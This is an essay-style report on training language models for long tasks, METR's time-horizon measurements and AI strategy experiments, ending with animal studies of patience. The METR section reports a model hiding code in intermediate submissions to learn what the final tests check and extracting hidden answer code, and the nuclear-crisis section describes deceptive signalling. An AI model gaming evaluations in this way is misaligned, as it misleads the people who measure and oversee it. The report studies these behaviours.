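If short problems can be strung together into long ones, developers have almost unlimited material for long-task training. *h1* (2025) describes training a model on chains of problems from GSM8K, a collection of maths problems for schoolchildren of about eleven or twelve. Later steps in each chain depended on earlier ones, and the model was rewarded only for the outcome of the whole chain. The chains became more complex as training went on.

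Lengthening the chains gradually makes this feasible. A model that gets each link right half the time would complete a ten-link chain about once in 1,000 attempts. If it first learns to solve nine-link chains reliably, it will complete a ten-link chain about half the time. *h1* includes a proof that such a curriculum needs exponentially fewer examples than training on full-length chains from the start, and that its learning signal is comparable to that from rewarding every step.

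Training on the chained problems multiplied accuracy on harder tests, including competition maths, by up to 2.06. This is encouraging because nobody had to write new long problems or grade the steps. But 2.06 was the largest gain, and a low score can still be low after doubling. The method also requires knowing the right answer to every part of a chain, which is easy for school maths but impossible for decisions like a company merger.

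A controlled study by Microsoft Research suggests that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones. According to the summary *Horizon Generalization*, the researchers kept the rules and the reasoning the same and changed only the distance to the goal. Models that learned well at short distances failed at long ones, where there were far more possible paths and it was no longer clear which actions deserved credit. The summary reports that shortening the effective horizon solved the problem, while adding computing power did not.

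Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used much more realistic tasks in *KLong*. Their model had to reproduce machine-learning research papers by writing the code and running the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. They first trained it to imitate thousands of work records from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, split into overlapping pieces that fitted into its memory. They then applied RL in three stages, stopping attempts after two, four and six hours respectively. Another AI model graded whatever the trained model had produced by the time limit.

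| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.63 |
| After imitating long work records | 55.92 |
| After RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After RL with a four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| After RL with a six-hour limit | 62.59 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which also raised the model's average number of turns from about 115 to 733. So the model learned to keep working for hours largely by copying a system that already did. RL then added almost seven points. The later stages also benefited from the earlier training, so the table cannot show how much of that gain came from the longer limits.

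Liu and colleagues also compared the model before and after RL on tasks it had not trained for. It fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. It succeeded on 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. In 22 machine-learning competitions, it did better in five and worse in two. The changes are mostly positive, but differences this small could easily be luck, and all of these tests involve programming.

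### From one subject to another

Skills sometimes transfer between subjects with very little extra training. In his interview with Patel, Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 examples of the model admitting that it could not do such things were enough to fix the problem, even for abilities the examples did not mention. Similarly, a model that learned to be a helpful assistant in English behaved well in Spanish. In both cases the model probably already had the knowledge and only needed to learn when to use it.

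Games offer a harder test of whether skills carry over. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues trained a small language model to play Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with a three-card deck, against copies of itself. Its scores rose by 8.6% on maths tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning, although its training included no maths problems. It did better than a model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers found that it used some of the same methods in poker and maths, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

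This result is encouraging for anyone hoping for a general strategist, but the size of the gain depends on the starting model. The model had little training beyond pretraining, so almost any practice at reasoning might have helped. When the same team applied the method to a model that already reasoned well, the average gain was 2%. The gains were also measured in maths and question answering, which leaves open whether poker practice makes a model better at reading a business rival.

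Whether training on maths improves a model's other abilities seems to depend partly on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that, for most of those that had improved at maths, the gains did not carry over to other areas. When they trained copies of one model on maths alone, those trained with RL generalised well to other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

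In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models on 92,000 problems from six areas. The models improved readily at maths, code and science when trained with RL on other subjects, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when they practised those tasks directly. Pretraining had covered the first three areas heavily, but not the other three.

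Strategy could fall on either side of that line. Pretraining data includes plenty of writing about strategy, but strategists never write down much of what they know, and those who publish memoirs tend to be the ones who succeeded.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

These results leave open whether RL teaches a model something new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Researchers have tried to tell the difference with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

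pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves each problem in a test 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is over 99%. An RL-trained version that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60% on both measures. It would be far more useful than the original, but it could no longer reach some answers that the original could.

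Yang Yue and colleagues reported a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). RL-trained models did better than the original models when each had only a few attempts, but the originals overtook them when given many. This held in maths, code and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models were already capable of the reasoning the trained models used. Training on a stronger model's output, by contrast, could add new reasoning.

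In *Spurious Rewards*, published that same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-focused model, with random rewards, and its score on a standard maths test rose by 21 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining. Random rewards often failed to improve other families of models, which is a good reason to be careful about general claims based on Qwen models alone, including some of the results above.

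The other side objects that most RL runs are too short and narrow to produce anything new. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model beat the original across a wide range of k, and it solved some kinds of problem that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. However, the original had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL, so RL had already influenced it indirectly.

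Pass@k is a crude measure at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. Even without guessing, a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Yue and colleagues dealt with this partly by reading some of the original models' solutions, and they found valid ones.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing skills that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), they made up functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. Once a model had learned the individual functions, RL on combinations of two taught it to combine more than two. Neither practising single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the combinations had this effect. The ability to combine also carried over to a different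 task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

The most plausible reconciliation seems to be that RL has trouble creating basic skills, because it cannot reward what a model never does, but can teach a model to combine skills it already has into something it could not do before. For a language model learning strategy, the basic skills might be bluffing, making alliances and estimating risks, all of which appear in its training text. The model would still need practice combining them in situations where doing so is rewarded.

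The dispute also matters less for long tasks than it first appears, because RL could make much longer tasks feasible even if it only made existing skills more reliable. If it raises success per step from 90% to 99.9%, a model that could complete about seven steps half the time can now complete about 693. The original model would need more than 10³¹ attempts, on average, to complete a 693-step task once.

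### Where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics shows how far skills can carry over to long, unfamiliar tasks when the results can be reliably checked. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled other central questions in the field, and within a day of its discovery it existed in a form that a computer could check line by line. A research proof is a long task made of dependent steps, and one false step can invalidate it, so length alone is no longer a convincing barrier.

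AI has improved more slowly on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on those with easily verified results. They asked whether agents built on leading models could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This fits Schulman's guess that taste and ambiguity would remain problems after coherence improved.

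The evidence is still thin. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so a rejection doesn't measure how far a paper fell short. The gap may not be permanent, because developers can make some open-ended work gradable by writing detailed marking schemes, as Liu and colleagues did for research papers. Their AI grader ranked three other models in the same order as the official grader but scored all of them higher, giving GPT-5 about 61 points instead of 52. A model trained heavily on such a grader's scores could learn to exploit whatever inflates them.

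Strategy is harder to grade than a research paper because results take years and depend partly on luck. Suppose one strategy wins 60% of the time and another 40%. It would take around 50 trials of each to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. A chess program can play those games in moments. A company that tried each strategy for five years at a time would need 500 years, and its competitors would change during the test.

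Experts could instead judge the plans in advance, following Cotra's idea of rewarding behaviour that people expect to have good results. The system would then learn to make plans that experts approve of. That might be enough to match the experts, but they would probably mark down an unfamiliar plan whose merits they could not see. For example, a judge with less than eight years' experience of the game might have rated OpenAI Five poorly for abandoning the safer side of its territory.

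Cotra also described a more ambitious route, in which developers would place many copies of a system in rich simulated worlds to compete and cooperate over episodes lasting several years of the copies' own experience. The simulator could score their performance, and the need to outmanoeuvre one another might drive them towards general strategic skill, as Cotra suggests it did for human ancestors. But the simulation would have to run much faster than real time, so only a tiny proportion of the copies' interactions could be with people, and most of what they knew about people would have to come from what they had read.

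## How far have present systems got in long tasks and in strategy?

The most widely quoted measurements of AI on long tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models. METR gives AI agents a collection of tasks and pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the same tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each agent tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

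In a post about the statistics, METR gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 roughly fits METR's results. With those values, Claude would complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 70 minutes.

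That is a slower decline than a constant error rate per step would produce. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but here it is about a tenth. One reason is that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures are therefore not slips that a second attempt would fix.

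The time horizon measures how hard the tasks an agent can do are, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another fault. METR's tasks are therefore a reasonable test of long chains of dependent steps.

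### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how quickly the horizon has grown.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
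| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures in the first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. They are probably a little high, because in March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 55 hours, but no task was longer than 30 hours.

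METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the first results from them on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, faster than METR's long-run figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

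Those estimates can be far off. When METR compared earlier ones with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the longest tasks on any list are likely to include several whose lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models.

The fitted curve can also give misleading estimates. When a METR analyst changed Opus 4.6's data to show it solving every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the estimate to just over seven hours. Most of that change came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published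 tasks.

Some corrections raise METR's time horizons. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included those failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

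Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how human time translates into difficulty for AI, and found almost no increase in difficulty between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fast doubling within that range is weak evidence of how hard the next doubling will be.

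If the error rate per step were constant, the 99% horizon would be 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. On the curve for Opus 4.6, it is about 2,100 times shorter, or roughly 20 seconds. The 20-second figure is unreliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could change them completely.

Cheating complicates the measurement further. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Finding a weakness in a test is a kind of strategic skill, but METR's reviewers caught these attempts, and a plan against people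 would have to keep working after they noticed it.

### Work without an answer key

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained, has clear success criteria and can be scored automatically. An agent doesn't have to win anyone over, and no rival changes plans in response to it. A model could have a month-long horizon on such tasks without any of the skill a negotiator needs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole result instead of running tests.

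The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers marked them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, the models' designs were "clearly below the bar", but those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

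OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still did the strategic part of the research, setting the priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI published a second set of measurements in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These large gains in seven months show that progress extends beyond tidy benchmarks.

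But the levels are well below what METR's curve would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as Opus 4.6 should complete about 83% of three-hour tasks and 76% of six-hour ones. Even a 16-hour horizon would imply 73% and 64%. The comparison is rough, since some of the work may have gone to weaker models, some requests may have been impossible, and a researcher may step in for reasons other than failure.

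Success rates varied more by kind of work than by task length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring may take a long time but require very few decisions, like the toy example in which a simulated body only has to keep walking left.

Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, thinks the gap discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons at 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as 16 minutes and nine minutes.

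These ratios exaggerate the difference in success rates because METR's curve is shallow, so a moderate fall in the success rate greatly shortens the tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, a 33-fold gap in horizon would result if agents completed about a third of real tasks at a length where they complete 80% of benchmark tasks. That is still a serious shortfall, and it is consistent with OpenAI's 35%. Naam also compares the companies' records with horizons inferred from a general index of AI ability, rather than horizons METR measured directly.

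The newest models still fall short of human performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of overall ability.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

The most informative recent experiment on strategy against an opponent is a tournament run by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, and reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against itself. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

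On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities, then forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal, which stated what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, from surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the players never saw, with 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

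Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The results between rivals differed sharply:

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

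When little was at stake, Claude's signals were reliable, and 84% of its actions matched them. In the middle of the escalation ladder, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and near the top, 60% were. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high. The other models never adjusted, although they had a record of what Claude had done.

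GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it signalled restraint and held to it even as its position got worse, and its opponents learned that they could push it. The highest escalation level it reached in a typical open-ended game was 175. With a deadline, that rose to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and expected a conventional attack.

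The models predicted their opponents fairly well on average. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Their forecasts were much worse at the moments that decided games. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude had a large lead and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop short of one.

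Recognising their own weaknesses also did little to help the models. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risk of further escalation, but jumped to 850 on the same turn. GPT-5.2 correctly observed that its awareness of the situation was not leading it to correct its mistakes, but it kept making them. The ability to judge one's own chances is likewise useful only if the judgement changes what a player does.

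The models were also poor at giving up a failing plan. Eight of the 30 options involved concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. The models never accepted a small loss in exchange for a better position later, as people in a crisis sometimes do.

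### Was GPT-5.2 being patient?

GPT-5.2's 18 quiet turns followed by a nuclear strike look like strategic patience, as if the model gave up early gains to seem harmless, then exploited that reputation once its opponent could no longer respond. Payne leaves open whether the model intended this, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The main reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 was waiting strategically is that it was just as restrained in open-ended games, where restraint never helped it. A player waiting for the right moment should have acted before its position collapsed, but GPT-5.2 kept waiting and lost all four games. A simpler explanation is that it was cautious by default and a deadline overrode its caution by making defeat certain. With a deadline, it also didn't have to work out when to act, which is the hardest part of a waiting strategy. Strategists outside a simulation usually have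 to work that out for themselves.

The details of the famous strike fit this explanation at least as well. On the turn before it, GPT-5.2 signalled 350 but did only 80. It was bluffing upwards, which would be unlikely to make it seem harmless. On the final turn it signalled 725 and chose 725, without deception, and one of the simulation's accidents then turned that into all-out nuclear war. An accident also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out strike, and only Gemini ever chose one deliberately.

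The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its twelve games, there would be about a 3% chance that it lost all four open-ended games. That is suggestive, but Payne could have compared the games in several other ways, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison would look unusual by chance. The mix of opponents also differed. Three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player in open-ended games, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini. But against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games.

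Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. For example, a regime facing collapse by turn 20 has a reason to gamble that a great power in a slow border dispute does not. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be an easy way to isolate the deadline's effect. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, added more noise.

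Some of Claude's apparent cunning also results from Payne's decision to group its actions by how aggressive they were. If a player's actions differed from its signals purely at random, its most aggressive actions would still tend to overshoot the signal, and its mildest would tend to fall short. Claude's data fit this pattern, since its low-level actions were usually milder than the signal when the two didn't match. Randomness alone may not explain why the share of matching actions fell from 84% to 27% in the middle of the ladder. Grouping the turns by signal instead would be a fairer test.

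Some of the models' "personalities" came from the instructions. Payne describes Gemini as a madman who used unpredictability as a tool, but the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader against itself, it also wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability to keep the other side uncertain. The procedure also made every model reflect and forecast before it acted, and a model might do neither without being told to.

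All three models are now far behind the frontier, and the tournament had no human players to serve as a baseline. Historical leaders used nuclear weapons far less readily than the models did, but they are a poor baseline because they faced real consequences. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that did include people. In its simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models were also easily swayed by how the scenario was framed and failed to take proper account of differences between opponents.

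In the tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 won more games than GPT-5.2 and beat it every time there was no deadline. Yet on METR's original suite, Sonnet 4 had a time horizon of 75 minutes, while GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, had one of 138 minutes. So few games are weak evidence about which model is the better strategist, but they don't support the idea that skill at long software tasks and skill against an opponent improve together.

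### Running a business and playing against people

Business simulations test whether a system can keep a plan going without a deadline. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in early 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a full run takes thousands of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with an average of about $2,200. One person finished with $844 in a single attempt.

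Some runs went far worse than the average suggests. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then drifted into irrelevant activity from which it rarely recovered. In one run, a model decided that the daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so forgetting alone does not explain them. The models seem to have been unable to notice that a plan had gone wrong and calmly make another. They are nearly two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about present systems. The comparison with human performance was also weak, because it relied on one person's only attempt.

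Repeated two-player games test how a model deals with a rival more directly than running a vending machine does, and they are quick enough to run in large numbers. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each can gain in the short run by betraying the other. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. Gemini exploited cooperative players and punished those who betrayed it, and Claude was more flexible. These were earlier models than the ones in the nuclear tournament, but the OpenAI models' behavior was strikingly similar to GPT-5.2's passivity there. This makes that passivity look more like a lasting tendency of OpenAI's models than a chance result from four games.

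The models' written reasoning in that study covered both how long the game might last and what kind of opponent they faced, which is evidence of two parts of strategic competence. But the game is very simple, with two possible moves and payoffs known to both players.

The best evidence from play against people comes from Diplomacy, a much richer game. Seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Players must cooperate to avoid being crushed early, but they are betrayed if they trust everybody. According to Payne, AI systems had shown superhuman play in versions without communication by 2021.

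The following year Meta's Cicero played the full game in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It had to predict what six other players would do, maintain alliances and persuade people in ordinary English, so it showed more of the components of strategic competence at a human level than any of the newer experiments above.

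Cicero was a narrow system whose strategy came from a planning component separate from its language model. The planner, trained with reinforcement learning through self-play, predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. The language model, trained on messages from tens of thousands of human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero's developers kept the planner close to human styles of play because a strategy that works against copies of the system can fail with human allies. Narrow training therefore produced human-level strategy against people, but only for one game with a fixed board, agreed scoring and a large archive of human games.

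## Does waiting for a larger reward require human-level intelligence?

GPT-5.2's 18 quiet turns in Payne's nuclear tournament could have come from cunning, or from a cautious habit that ended only under a deadline. The same doubt applies to any animal or program that waits, because very different mechanisms can produce patience. People nonetheless tend to see it as a mark of intelligence, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has remarked.

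### Four ways to wait

Suppose a woman would get a better price for her house by waiting, and she waits because a contract forbids her to sell before June. She is following a fixed rule, which requires only a clock or a trigger. Some seeds wait this way, sprouting only after a cold winter. This kind of waiting doesn't use a discount factor because it doesn't involve comparing rewards.

A person may hold out for a larger reward because waiting has worked before. To learn this habit, a learner needs repeated experience of similar situations and some way for a late reward to strengthen an earlier action. The discount factor can determine which habit forms, but the learner still needs the experience and a way to learn from it.

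She may also imagine next spring with each sum of money in the bank and choose the future she prefers. This requires a model of where each option leads, including options she has never tried. Once she has imagined these futures, she can use a discount factor to weigh them against each other.

Finally, she may be holding out for a better offer from a buyer who is looking at other houses. The discount factor only measures how much less she values a later payment, so she also has to judge what the buyer will do, how strong her own position is, and when waiting another week would lose the sale.

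Waiting out of habit can look the same as choosing between imagined futures until circumstances change. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 3 points in ten steps, a learner that has come to prefer the 3 points may store them as a single value, which doesn't record when they will arrive. If the game is then changed to end after five steps, the learner will keep waiting for the 3 points until repeated failures to collect them lower that value. Researchers at Indiana University are developing models that instead store expected rewards along a timeline, with more detail for the near future than for the distant future. An agent with such a timeline can adjust to a new deadline without learning the task again.

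### Pigeons and cuttlefish

James Mazur and Alexandra Logue published an experiment in 1978 in which pigeons learned to wait for more grain. Pecking one key gave a bird two seconds of access to grain immediately, and pecking the other gave it six seconds after a six-second delay. Four pigeons that faced this choice without preparation almost never waited. If six seconds of grain is worth three times as much as two seconds, these four behaved as if a reward lost half its value in less than four seconds.

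Four other pigeons started with a six-second delay on both keys, so choosing the larger reward meant no extra waiting. Over more than 11,000 trials, Mazur and Logue gradually shortened the delay before the small reward until it was immediate. These birds chose the large reward significantly more often than the first group. Two of them still preferred it after the experimenters swapped the keys, so those two had learned more than a habit of pecking on one side. A bird that could compare the two outcomes in advance would hardly have needed so many trials, so the result is good evidence of a trained habit and gives no reason to suspect foresight.

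Cuttlefish can wait much longer. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Schnell and colleagues let six cuttlefish either eat a piece of king prawn at once or leave it and wait for a live grass shrimp, which they prefer. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10, and the longest each animal would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* compares the longest waits to those of chimpanzees.

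Cuttlefish may be able to wait without thinking ahead as chimpanzees might. According to the University of Texas Marine Science Institute's *The Self Control of Cuttlefish*, the researchers had already taught the animals how the chambers worked, including that approaching one prey made the other inaccessible. A habit learned from that training could be enough to explain the waiting. Cuttlefish may also inherit a tendency to wait. They spend long periods camouflaged on the seabed and leave briefly to feed, and the researchers suggest that their self-control is a by-product of this way of life.

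The cuttlefish that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two colours signalled food, and to relearn when the experimenters switched them. This suggests a link between patience and intelligence, but the study tested only six animals. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so we can't tell much from this study about how strong the link is in the species as a whole.

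### Jays that stored breakfast

Scrub-jays are better evidence of foresight. In a 2007 study, Raby and colleagues gave California scrub-jays access to one of two compartments on each of six days. One compartment had food in the mornings, and the other had none for the first two hours. On the sixth evening, the birds could store pine nuts in both compartments for the only time in the experiment. Susan Milius reported in *Science News* that the eight jays put most of their nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts and the other kibble, and the jays stored more of each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

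*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) explains that jays in other experiments stored food several times and found out what became of it, so they could repeat whatever had worked. Raby's jays had only one chance, so they had no earlier stores in the experiment to learn from. However, jays might have an inherited tendency to spread each type of food as widely as possible, which would protect it from thieves. This tendency would produce the same result without the birds thinking about the future.

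Amodio and colleagues tested the two explanations on nine Eurasian jays, using three compartments and a feeding schedule under which planning and spreading would produce opposite patterns. Two experiments supported neither explanation. The results best fit an even distribution of food among the compartments. When other researchers repeated the breakfast experiment with Canada jays, the birds stored food where it was usually available, the opposite of what Raby's jays had done.

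*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) suggests how a jay could seem to plan without imagining the future. Its simulated birds have hunger, simple reward learning, and a memory of what they hid, where, and how long ago. If a bird returns to a tray and finds its worms gone, the tray reactivates the memory of hiding them, and the disappointment weakens the tendency to hide worms there. Memory lets a reward affect a decision made days earlier without passing credit back through every moment in between. The model also has a rule for birds that have never recovered any stores. Being hungry in a place slowly strengthens their tendency to store food there, which is enough to produce the breakfast result.

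Brea and colleagues compared this model with one that replays past events to predict what will happen next. Across 28 experiments, the simpler model did at least as well. It reproduced the results of the most important statistical tests about half the time with simulated groups as small as the real ones, and 85% to 90% of the time with groups ten times larger. But the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each experiment, because a single set could not account for the differences between experiments, and this makes the good fit less impressive. The model shows that a jay could behave this way without foresight, though it doesn't establish whether real jays have any. Brea and colleagues also suggest that the Canada jay study, with six birds, may have been too small to detect the effect.

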